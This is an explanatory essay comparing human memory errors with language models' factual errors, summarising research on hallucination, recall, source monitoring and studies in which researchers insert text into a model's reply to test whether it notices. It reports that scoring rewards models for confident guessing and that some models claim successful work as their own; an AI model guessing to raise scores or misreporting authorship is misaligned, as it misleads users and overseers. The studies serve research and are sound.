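# Human memory errors as models for the factual errors of language models

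## How people misremember and how language models store facts

A memory error is a mismatch between what a person remembers and what that person experienced or learned. Psychologists distinguish several kinds: people confuse where a memory came from, adopt details that someone suggested, merge two experiences into one, or remember the meaning of a story but not its wording. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make errors, stating falsehoods in fluent, confident prose. Several authors have used the psychological categories to describe or explain these falsehoods, and others have run memory experiments on the models.

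A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Engineers usually call its false statements hallucinations. In people, that word means perceiving something that is not there. It doesn't fit a program that writes text very well, which is one reason authors have looked to memory for better terms.

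In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and his co-authors call such an answer a guess. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Developers who tune models to score well on these tests therefore reward guessing. Kalai and his co-authors also derive a statistical lower limit on the error rate of a model that has completed only its first stage of training. If a fifth of all birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect such a model to get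 at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The three different dates are consistent with guessing, since a model that had stored a single wrong date would probably have given it more than once.

Other wrong answers look more like misremembering. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues argue that recent models have stored most of the facts they get wrong but fail to recall them. Wrong answers can also be described as inventions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the psychiatric term confabulation for errors where the relevant memory is absent or inaccessible, and separates these from errors a model makes despite holding the right information. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* describes a related distinction that the philosopher Sarah Robins draws for people, in which misremembering, unlike confabulation, depends on information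 retained from the event.

The birthday answer alone does not show which description is right. One would also need to know whether the date appeared in the training text and whether rewording the question would get the model to produce it. The remedy depends on the cause. If the fact is missing, the model needs more training data. If the fact is stored but the model cannot reach it, the model needs a better way to retrieve it. If the model is guessing, the remedy is to use tests that give credit for admitting ignorance.

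### Constructive memory and Schacter's seven sins

Philosophers long treated memory as a copying device. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* traces this "xerox model" from Plato's block of wax to Hume, who attributed every departure from the original to a defect. Psychologists have largely abandoned the model, beginning with Frederic Bartlett's experiments on memory for stories and drawings, published in 1932. On the constructive view, people store very little word for word. They build a representation when they take something in, leaving out some details and adding inferences. As *State-Dependent Memory* explains, they build it again when they retrieve it, using general knowledge to fill out the stored fragments.

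*Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (Puddifoot and Bortolotti, 2018) describes an experiment in which people spent ten minutes in an office and then listed what they had seen. They regularly listed typical office objects that were not there.

That mistake involves both episodic and semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory for a particular event, including its time, place and source. Semantic memory is general knowledge that a person holds without remembering how they learned it. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is semantic memory, while remembering the lesson in which a teacher said so is episodic memory. In the office experiment, the participants' episodic memory of one office included objects that came from their semantic knowledge of offices.

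The psychologist Daniel Schacter proposed the best-known classification of memory errors in 1999 and reviewed it two decades later. Schacter (2021), in *The seven sins of memory*, distinguishes three sins of omission, in which information fails to come to mind:

- Transience: information becomes less accessible as time passes.
- Absent-mindedness: attention lapses, so that a person never properly takes something in or fails to think of it at the right moment.
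- Blocking: a person has stored the information but temporarily cannot reach it, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue.

The other four are sins of commission, in which something comes to mind that is wrong or unwelcome:

- Misattribution: a person assigns a memory or an idea to the wrong source.
- Suggestibility: suggestion or misinformation from outside implants a false memory.
- Bias: present knowledge, beliefs and feelings distort the memory of the past.
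- Persistence: a person keeps remembering an event against their will.

Schacter argues that these errors are by-products of processes that serve people well. Puddifoot and Bortolotti give the example of Antonia, who leaves her shopping list at work. She had noticed that the butter, eggs, baking powder and flour on it were the ingredients of a cake. Summarising the list this way may make her wrongly recall in the shop that sugar was on it. But it also lets her remember what the shopping was for after she forgets the exact items, so she comes home with most of what her partner needs.

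Schacter first based this argument on functional and evolutionary reasoning, with little experimental support, but he now cites several lines of evidence. People who falsely remember a word related to a studied list can do better afterwards on creative problems and analogies. Imagining future events draws on the same processes as remembering, and it can increase memory errors. Perhaps the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which participants link two episodes that share an element. Those who correctly infer the connection mix up the details of the two episodes more often than those who miss it.

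Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. A program that only reproduced passages from an error-free training text would never state a falsehood, but it would fail at modelling language, which requires producing sentences it has not met. They show that this requirement leads to errors even when the training text contains none. In both people and models, errors result from going beyond stored copies, but this similarity does not establish that the underlying processes are alike.

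### Where a language model holds a fact

A system built on a language model can hold a fact in the model's weights, in its context window or in an external store.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the network computes. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network a stretch of text, compares its predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. The network stores facts as a side effect, since one that predicts "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" has in some form retained the fact. This knowledge is called parametric memory, and the model recalls it when a question makes the right tokens probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that training aims at a plausible continuation, so when the network lacks a fact, the most probable continuation is still a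 fluent, confident answer.

A language model can encode a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer would appear, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% without first generating intermediate reasoning.

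Some of the gap arises because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. This less easily explains the difference between popular and rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Wikipedia is a favourable case, however, and a fact such as a computer scientist's birthday may well be missing from the weights altogether.

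Schacter's blocking also has a counterpart in language models. People with a name on the tip of the tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. A first token gives away part of the answer, so a correction does not prove that the model held the fact. The researchers therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same type and prior probability, and found that models continued the correct ones with more confidence. They present the human case as "a motivating analogy" and claim no shared mechanism.

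The context window is the text a model can read while it answers, including the conversation so far. A fact enters the window when a user types it, a program pastes in a document, or the model itself writes it. The model's weights don't change. *PatchLens* (2026), a work on explaining models to non-experts, includes a quiz question on this point. The model retrieves the fact by a matching process. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that compute weighted similarities between tokens anywhere in the text. Janik (2023) stresses in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* that the network can access all the preceding text at once, so there is no period during which a memory trace could fade.

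The context window is a very good memory by human standards. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to twenty without error. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks. They do make errors when the material is longer and more confusing, but they seldom invent an answer. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) classified some 15,000 errors that 54 models made when earlier and later values in a sequence competed with each other. In many cases the model returned nothing or a value from another position in the sequence. Less than 1% of the errors were values that occurred nowhere in the sequence.

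An external store is a database, a set of files or a search index outside the model. A program writes facts into it as text. When a question arrives, a retrieval program selects passages that seem relevant and copies them into the context window, which is the only way a stored fact reaches the model. Each step can fail. *MemFail* (2026) describes Amara, who writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. A question asked whether she would write from a distant resort. The retrieval program supplied a note that she writes during "certain visits to places" and left out the hometown, so the model lacked the detail it needed to answer correctly and answered "Maybe".

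Most experiments on human memory test episodic memory for recent material. Participants study words, pictures or a film, and minutes or days later the experimenter asks what was there. The factual errors that trouble users of language models mostly concern general knowledge stored in the weights. An experimenter who wants to run a human procedure on a model can paste the study list into the context window, but this tests a store in which current models rarely err. The alternative is to ask questions that the model must answer from its weights. This tests the store where the errors occur, but the experimenter has usually had no control over what material the model was trained on, how often, or in what surroundings.

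Some human errors do concern general knowledge and offer a closer comparison, such as the tip-of-the-tongue state and the Moses illusion. In the Moses illusion, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

### Recall, recognition and the measure d'

Memory experiments mainly use two kinds of test. In a recall test, the participant produces the item ("Write down all the words you saw"). In a recognition test, the participant is given an item and judges whether it is old (studied) or new. People often recognise what they cannot recall. Calderon and colleagues found a comparable difference in models. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions about encoded facts when they were asked in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed, for example by naming a club and asking which band played its first concert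 there. Reversed questions were no harder than the others when the models could choose from several options.

In a recognition test, calling a studied item old is a hit and calling an unstudied item old is a false alarm. Neither rate means much without the other, since a participant who says "old" every time scores 100% hits. Psychologists combine them in the sensitivity index d' (pronounced "d prime"):

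d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the value with that proportion of the standard normal distribution below it. The result is zero for a proportion of 0.50, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones.

Suppose a participant studies 40 words and then judges whether each word in a mix of those 40 and 40 new ones is old or new. She calls 32 of the studied words old, a hit rate of 0.80, and 8 of the new ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, her d' is 1.68. A second participant has 36 hits (0.90) and 14 false alarms (0.35), so his d' is 1.28 + 0.39, or 1.67. The two tell old words from new about equally well, but he is readier to say "old", so he gets more of the studied words right and falsely remembers nearly twice as many new ones.

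The distinction also applies to models, whose answers may lean towards "yes" for reasons unrelated to memory. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that this bias can make a model look more human than it is. Current models also tend to score near-perfectly, which can make d' harder to calculate. A hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 has no finite z value, so d' then needs a correction.

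### An early mapping from psychology to model errors

*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) was one of the first systematic attempts to sort model errors by psychological type. Others had already suggested replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", but Berberette et al. thought a single word was too coarse and proposed six terms, each with an example from a conversation with a model.

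| Term | In people | Proposed counterpart in models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source amnesia | Losing track of where information came from | Producing content without its correct origin | LLaMA-2 described detritivores, then cited a paper that does not exist |
| Availability heuristic | Judging by what comes to mind most easily | Drawing heavily on what the training text repeats often | GPT-3 called a nurse "she" without any information about gender |
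| Recency effect | Recalling or valuing the latest items more | Favouring recent interactions with users who like agreement | GPT-4 classified 17077 correctly as prime in March 2023 and wrongly in June |
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort from conflicting beliefs | Contradictions that stem from conflicting training text | LLaMA-2 described pitbulls as both easy and hard to train |
| Suggestibility | Taking outside suggestions into a memory | Taking a user's false claims into an answer | Bard withdrew a correct solution in calculus after the user objected |
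| Confabulation | Producing false memories without intent to deceive | A confident but misleading attempt to fulfil a request | ChatGPT denied that a paper gave a formula which the paper does give |

The paper calls its use of cognitive dissonance "strictly metaphorical", since models have no beliefs and feel no discomfort, and says the same of the word "intention" in its definition of confabulation. It also concedes that the categories overlap. The conversation in which LLaMA-2 invented a citation fits two of them: source amnesia, if the model took its description from some text and lost the connection, and confabulation, if it simply produced something in the form of a reference.

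Only source amnesia and suggestibility come from Schacter's scheme, where source amnesia falls under misattribution. The availability heuristic is a bias in judgement and cognitive dissonance is a conflict between beliefs, so neither is primarily an error of memory. The recency effect is the loosest match. In memory experiments, it means that people recall the last items of a list better, whereas the GPT-4 example concerns a change between two dates several months apart, for reasons OpenAI had not made public. The authors offer the link as speculation.

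The evidence for the mapping is weak, because single conversations with 2023 models, without comparison conditions, cannot show when an error occurs or why. The mapping is useful for the hypotheses it suggests. If models do have source amnesia, there might be a counterpart for them to the methods that help people with source monitoring, the psychologists' term for judging where a memory came from. Berberette and colleagues recommend building one. Later work has moved towards experiments. For instance, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, start from Schacter's seven sins and test whether models reproduce the human phenomena or depart from them.

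### Four tests of a likeness

The claim that a model misremembers as people do contains several claims, and evidence for one of them is often silent on the rest. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Does the model show the same error?
2. Does the error appear under the same conditions, growing and shrinking with the same factors?
3. Does it arise through a mechanism that plays the same role?
4. Does it respond in the same way to remedies?

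A model can score as well as people on a memory task and still make different errors. Wang and colleagues tried to make models as forgetful as people, first by telling them to imitate a person with limited memory and then by making them answer from four short notes. On the digit task, both methods brought the models' scores closer to human scores, but the models made different mistakes. When people gave a wrong sequence, it had the right length 55% of the time. For models imitating a person, the figure was 87%, because they typically reproduced the whole sequence with a digit or two changed in the middle. Models working from notes often stopped before the end of the sequence.

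Even when a language model makes the same errors as people under the same conditions, the underlying mechanisms may differ, as Janik's experiments show. He gave GPT-J, a model with about six billion weights, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, then an unfinished sentence about one of the people. Like people, the model best recalled facts from the beginning and end of the list. It also recalled a fact better when the list gave extra detail about it. Ten more facts about the same people reduced recall more than a similar length of text repeating "Humpty Dumpty". Repeating the list helped more after a gap. These results all agree with a century of findings on human memory.

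Janik nevertheless concludes that the causes mostly differ. He reasons that either the network's design happens to work somewhat like human memory, or the network learned the pattern from its training text, which people with human memories wrote. Two findings suggest that the design does not explain the advantage of late items, although it seems an obvious candidate because it marks how far apart two tokens are. The smallest model in a related family has the same design but lacks the effect. GPT-J also did badly when the question directly followed the list and improved when filler separated them, the reverse of what a built-in preference for nearby text would produce. Janik grants that these arguments are indirect, because he had no equally capable model of a different design to compare, and he thinks the damage from competing facts may well come from the network's matching process. On his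 account, the model's recall curve looks human largely because the model learned it from human writing.

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, predicts human choices very well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) found that ordinary language models with fairly simple prompts could come close to the same fit, which makes good prediction weak evidence that Centaur works as a mind does. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) states that similar behaviour does not imply shared mechanisms, although different behaviour does imply different ones. The second claim needs some care, because a model's answers can change with the wording and format of a prompt, so a difference may come from how the experimenter adapted the task.

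A human-like error pattern does not show which mechanism produced it. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in design, training or size to find out which features the pattern requires. Researchers can also alter a network's internal states and observe whether the error changes. To share a mechanism with human memory, a model needs a process with the same function, such as judging whether a statement came from the user or from the model itself, but that process need not be physically like a brain.

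Remedies for memory errors, too, can be only partly alike in people and models. People often resolve a tip-of-the-tongue state by deliberately thinking of related things until they remember the word. Calderon and colleagues found that intermediate reasoning before the answer recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This resembles the human pattern, and it is useful whatever its cause. The cue of Sok and colleagues also works on both people and models, but only someone who already has the answer can supply it.

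## Confusing one's own words with someone else's

In one common form of misattribution, people credit a friend with their own idea or claim a friend's idea as their own. Chatbots can make a similar mistake. If a chatbot guesses early in a conversation that a hall seats 300 people, it may later treat the figure as something the user said. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that a model with this weakness will mistake its own errors for facts the user supplied.

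### How people infer the source of a memory

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out a wider framework covering memories from any source. They applied it to eyewitness testimony, to fiction that people come to believe, and to cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes someone else's idea for a new one of their own.

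According to this framework, people infer a memory's source from its features, because the memory has no label that names the source. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) sorts these features into four groups: context, such as time and place; sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and cognitive operations, the traces of the person's thinking at the time. Someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of outside events typically contain more perceptual detail, while memories of one's own thoughts contain more traces of mental effort.

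The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* mentions the everyday case of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. If a man's memory of taking this morning's tablet includes a cold glass and a bitter taste, he will probably conclude at once that he took it. This is a heuristic judgement, which people make quickly and without much awareness. If he mainly remembers telling himself not to forget, he may stop and reason that he always takes the tablet at breakfast and skipped breakfast today, so he probably only planned to take it. Psychologists call this slower kind of judgement systematic. Both kinds can fail. For example, he may mistake a memory of taking yesterday's tablet, with the same glass and taste, for a memory of taking today's.

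There are three kinds of source judgement:

- Reality monitoring: a person separates what came from outside from what they produced themselves. ("Did she tell me that, or did I imagine it?")
- External source monitoring: a person separates two outside sources. ("Did I hear it from Anna or from Ben?")
- Internal source monitoring: a person separates two things of their own. ("Did I say that aloud or only think it?")

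A chatbot faces versions of all three. It may need to tell the user's words from its own, the user's words from those of a pasted document, or its answer from the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

In an early study, *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had college students take turns saying single words in two-person conversations, and later tested speakers and listeners on who had said each word. Speakers had to distinguish their own words from their partner's, which is called reality monitoring, while listeners had to distinguish between the words of two other people.

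People sometimes remember performing actions they only watched, or watching actions they performed. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* attributes both errors to features that the two memories share, such as the body parts involved and the path of the movement. Similarity also matters for objects. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin (1998) found that people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen or was related to it in meaning. The more objects it resembled, the more errors they made.

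### A word-pair test on six models

Ranjan and his co-authors adapted a human reality-monitoring experiment for six language models whose weights are publicly available. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, two with 12 billion weights and two with 27 billion. One version of each size had extra training to prepare it for storage at lower numerical precision. The other two models were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.

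The experiment used pairs of related words. In half the trials, the model received both words, such as *bed* and *pillow*, and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received *bed* and a blank, and had to generate the second word. It then rated how closely the words were related. Finally, it judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 6.

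The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways:

- Single-turn: the model did all of this in one reply, and each pair had a fresh context window.
- Trial-chain: the model did the same steps for a pair in four successive replies.
- Episodic-chain: the model completed 10 or 20 pairs, and only then answered questions about their sources. Each question showed only the first word of a pair.

In the single-turn and trial-chain tests, all six models correctly identified all of their own words. These scores are weak evidence about memory, since each model had produced the word moments earlier and still had it in its context. Most of the models also tended to answer "internal", which inflates the score. Their scores on supplied words varied widely. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% right in the single-turn test and 100% in the trial-chain test, whereas the standard 12-billion-weight Gemma got 47.9% right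 in the trial-chain test, which is about chance.

Some of the errors on supplied words arose before the model judged the source, when it wrote a different word from the one in the prompt. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. The right answer is then unclear, because the word in the reply is the model's own. In the single-turn test, the 12-billion-weight Gemma miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words, but it correctly judged all 53 that it copied accurately. In the trial-chain test it miscopied only 10.4%, but it judged just 53.5% of the accurately copied words to be external. Copying errors therefore explain its failures in the single-turn test but not in the trial-chain test.

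The episodic-chain test is closest to a human memory experiment, where the test comes after a delay. The researchers ran 4,800 of these conversations. In half of them, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous answer, which included the correct source during the source test. The table shows the average percentage of correct source judgements.

| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words |
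|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% |

Ranjan and his co-authors see the higher score for supplied words as what Johnson and Raye's theory predicts, since perceived items should leave richer memories. But a bias towards answering "external" would produce the same gap, and the d' values show that most of the models had this bias and little ability to tell the two kinds of word apart. With a hit defined as calling a self-generated word internal, the average hit rate without feedback was 0.385 and the false-alarm rate was 0.237, which gives a d' of only about 0.4. Most of this average comes from Llama 3.3, whose d' averaged 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. Most of the other models had a d' close to zero. One of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models called every self-generated word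 external in 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback.

Copying errors can't explain this result. When the researchers counted only the supplied words that the models had copied accurately, the models still got just 79.1% right without feedback.

### Feedback and confidence

Feedback removed the gap between the two kinds of words, but it did not make the models more accurate overall. The average of the two scores was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it. On average, the models answered "internal" more often but were no better at distinguishing the two kinds of words. Feedback also multiplied the odds of copying errors by 3.7.

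Results varied widely around the averages. Llama 3.3 improved slightly in the shorter conversations, to a d' of 2.28, while the standard 12-billion-weight Gemma fell to −0.95. A negative d' means a model calls supplied words internal more often than it does its own words. Swapping all of Gemma's answers would have put it well above chance, so its answers did depend on the source in some way. It may have had usable information and applied the labels backwards, or it may have reacted badly to the feedback messages. Ranjan and his co-authors note that other researchers have found models oversensitive to contradiction, but they did not examine the models' internal states, which might show the cause.

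In single trials, the models had been more confident when their judgements were correct. In the episodic-chain conversations, their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Average confidence in correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for correct answers without feedback and 0.06 points higher for incorrect answers with it. It varied far more with which model was answering than with whether the answer was right.

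Llama 3.3 was most accurate in the shorter conversations with feedback, but its confidence there was a poor guide to which answers were correct. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 34% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a difference in the model's confidence about the two sources. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became more informative. People have a related problem. In the human study that used the same kind of word pairs, participants were as certain of their wrong judgements about imagined words as of their right ones.

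### What a transcript changes

A person trying to remember who said something can rely only on memory, while a chatbot also has the transcript in its context window, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins.

In the episodic-chain test too, the earlier messages remained in the conversation. The speaker markers alone would not have settled the question, because the model had written the second word in its own reply in both cases, but a model could have found the pair and checked whether the user's message contained a word or a blank. A d' near zero therefore means that most of the models failed to look up the source or to use what they found, which is different from forgetting it.

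The size of the context window complicates this reading. The researchers ran the models with Ollama, a program for using open-weight models, and left the window at its default size. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory. A small window might have cut off the first messages, leaving the models nothing to look up, and the paper does not report whether this happened. A small window probably does not explain the whole result, because Llama 4 performed much like the smaller models even though it needs the most memory of the six and so would probably have had a large window.

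Transcripts can also mislead, because developers, and sometimes users, can write text into the model's side of a conversation. This technique is called prefilling. The labels then attribute words to the model that it did not produce. To notice this, the model must rely on something other than the labels, much like a person with an unlabelled memory.

### Words placed in a model's reply

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested what the company's Claude models rely on to tell their own words from someone else's. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but instead of letting it answer, he put a random word such as "bread" into its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, and the models typically answered that it was an accident.

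A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, or it could use its internal state from just before the reply, when it had already computed which words were likely to come next. To find out which, Lindsey altered the earlier state. He obtained a pattern of internal activity for "bread" by prompting the model with "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activity at points before the inserted word. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

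Adding the pattern later, while the model processed the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model consulted a record from before the word appeared, rather than favouring any word that was active when it answered. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable. He also notes that he used few wordings of the question, and that models never encounter this kind of interference in training.

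Like the human trace of mental effort, this record dates from the moment a word was produced and does not appear in the word itself. When a word comes to mind easily, people have few traces of effort to remember, so they tend to think that the word came from outside. The model, however, appears to check whether the word matches its prediction. If so, it should make the opposite error and claim an easy word as its own, even if someone else put it there. Experimenters could test this by inserting words that the model was very likely to choose anyway.

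Lindsey suggests that the check may come from parts of the network that compare each word with the model's prediction. These parts would help with ordinary text prediction, since an unexpected word often means the text after it will be harder to predict. Their signal may contain little detail. In a related experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with large open models. The models could detect something unusual even when they could not reliably name the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues conclude that this ability comes largely from post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an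 assistant.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of self-recognition in models without asking them about it. They gave five post-trained open models the same 20 prompts, then had each model process all the answers and measured its entropy, the spread of its probabilities over possible next tokens. Entropy is low when a model is sure what comes next. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama without post-training showed no such difference. The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was.

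The models could also report that someone had prefilled their reply, but G. and Lindsey found that they used a different mechanism to do this, which became active only just before the report. A model's processing may therefore distinguish its own text from other text even when its answers about the source are wrong. This could also be true of the models that scored near chance on the word pairs.

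### Tests on more capable models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer insertions, mostly on more capable models. They collected 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven different wordings of the question. They inserted text favouring the option the model had not chosen into its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, then asked the model whether any of its text had come from elsewhere.

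Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never labelled its own text as inserted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was 55 to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results depended heavily on how the question was worded, and with the most effective prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

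Style was a major cue, as Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it. In about a quarter of the trials with inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion. This is another sign that a model can respond to foreign text while claiming it as its own.

In longer transcripts, the models used cues that had little to do with authorship. On software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages, and its judgements changed when the researchers removed the tags. People use similar cues in systematic judgements, such as whether a statement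 is the kind of thing they would say. This reasoning works only when the cue correlates with the source.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they showed all the models the same conversations with some of the assistant's turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best. It would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

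### How far the likeness goes

Models make the same basic error as people, attributing their own words to the user and accepting other people's words as their own. People make this error less often on word-pair tasks like this one. They score well above chance, while most of the six open-weight models hardly distinguished the two sources after a delay. More capable models might do better, particularly if they check the transcript.

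The conditions under which people and models make this error are less similar. On word pairs, people consistently tend to think they saw a word they had imagined. The open-weight models leaned towards "internal" in single trials and towards "external" after a delay. Opus 4.5 tended to claim inserted text as its own, while Opus 4.6 rejected most of its own work on software tasks. People also confuse imagined and perceived items more when the items are related, but how closely the words in a pair were related made almost no difference to the models' source judgements. If anything, a closer relationship helped the models copy the words accurately. This comparison is only suggestive, since nearly all the word pairs were related to some degree.

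The Claude experiments provide some evidence that the model infers where a word came from by using a record that is not in the text, a process with the same role as human source monitoring. Ranjan and his co-authors measured only the open-weight models' answers on the word pairs, so it is unclear whether those models did anything similar.

Remedies that change a model's willingness to give a particular answer are of limited use. Feedback had this effect on average in the word-pair test. Warning models that someone might tamper with their replies helped them detect more insertions, but it also made them reject more text they had actually written. Asking people directly about sources can help them, but whether it helps models needs separate evidence. Unlike people, a model in a conversation can also search the transcript before answering, but this works only for information that entered through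 the conversation, not for facts learned in training.

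## Facts stored without their source

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia cannot remember where they learned it. This is called source amnesia, and it is normal for general knowledge. People come across the same fact in lessons, newspapers and conversations, and they rarely need to know which came first.

Psychologists can measure the loss of a source by asking people how an answer comes to mind. In *Fact learning*, Barber, Rajaram and Marsh (2008) had people read stories that contained correct and misleading information, then mark their answers on a knowledge test as "Remember", "Just Know" or "Familiar". A "Remember" answer comes with a memory of reading the fact, which a "Just Know" answer lacks. Forgetting a source does harm mainly when the source was unreliable, because the person loses the reason to doubt the claim.

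### Learning false facts from stories

Readers of fiction have reason to doubt what they read, because they know the author may have made things up. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false information about the real world. On a later general knowledge test, the readers used the stories to answer questions and repeated false facts as well as true ones. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. A week later, it was strongest for questions the readers had already seen in the first session.

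The readers knew that they were using the stories, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe that they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the stories, so readers could connect a false fact with the story and still mistake it for old knowledge.

Readers pick up errors from stories even when the errors contradict well-known facts, as Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) note in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*. In an experiment reported in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), participants took a knowledge test before reading the stories. They later repeated story errors on questions they had first answered correctly, including those answered with the highest confidence. The stories misled them about known facts as much as about unknown ones.

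Warnings hardly help either. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, and the students relied on them just as much. Simpler stories made no difference, though they should have left readers more attention for spotting errors. Asking readers to check for an error after every sentence did help, but they still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments on the blog OnFiction. Rejecting a particular claim while reading it thus seems to protect readers from errors much more than general distrust of the source does.

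In the sleeper effect, a claim from an unreliable source becomes more persuasive over time. Suppose a woman reads that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure, then notices that the article is an advertisement by the tea's seller and dismisses the claim. Six weeks later, she remembers the claim but not that it came from an advertisement, and she finds it more believable than she did when she dismissed it. The usual explanation is that people store a claim separately from the reason for doubting it, and that the reason fades sooner or loses its connection to the claim.

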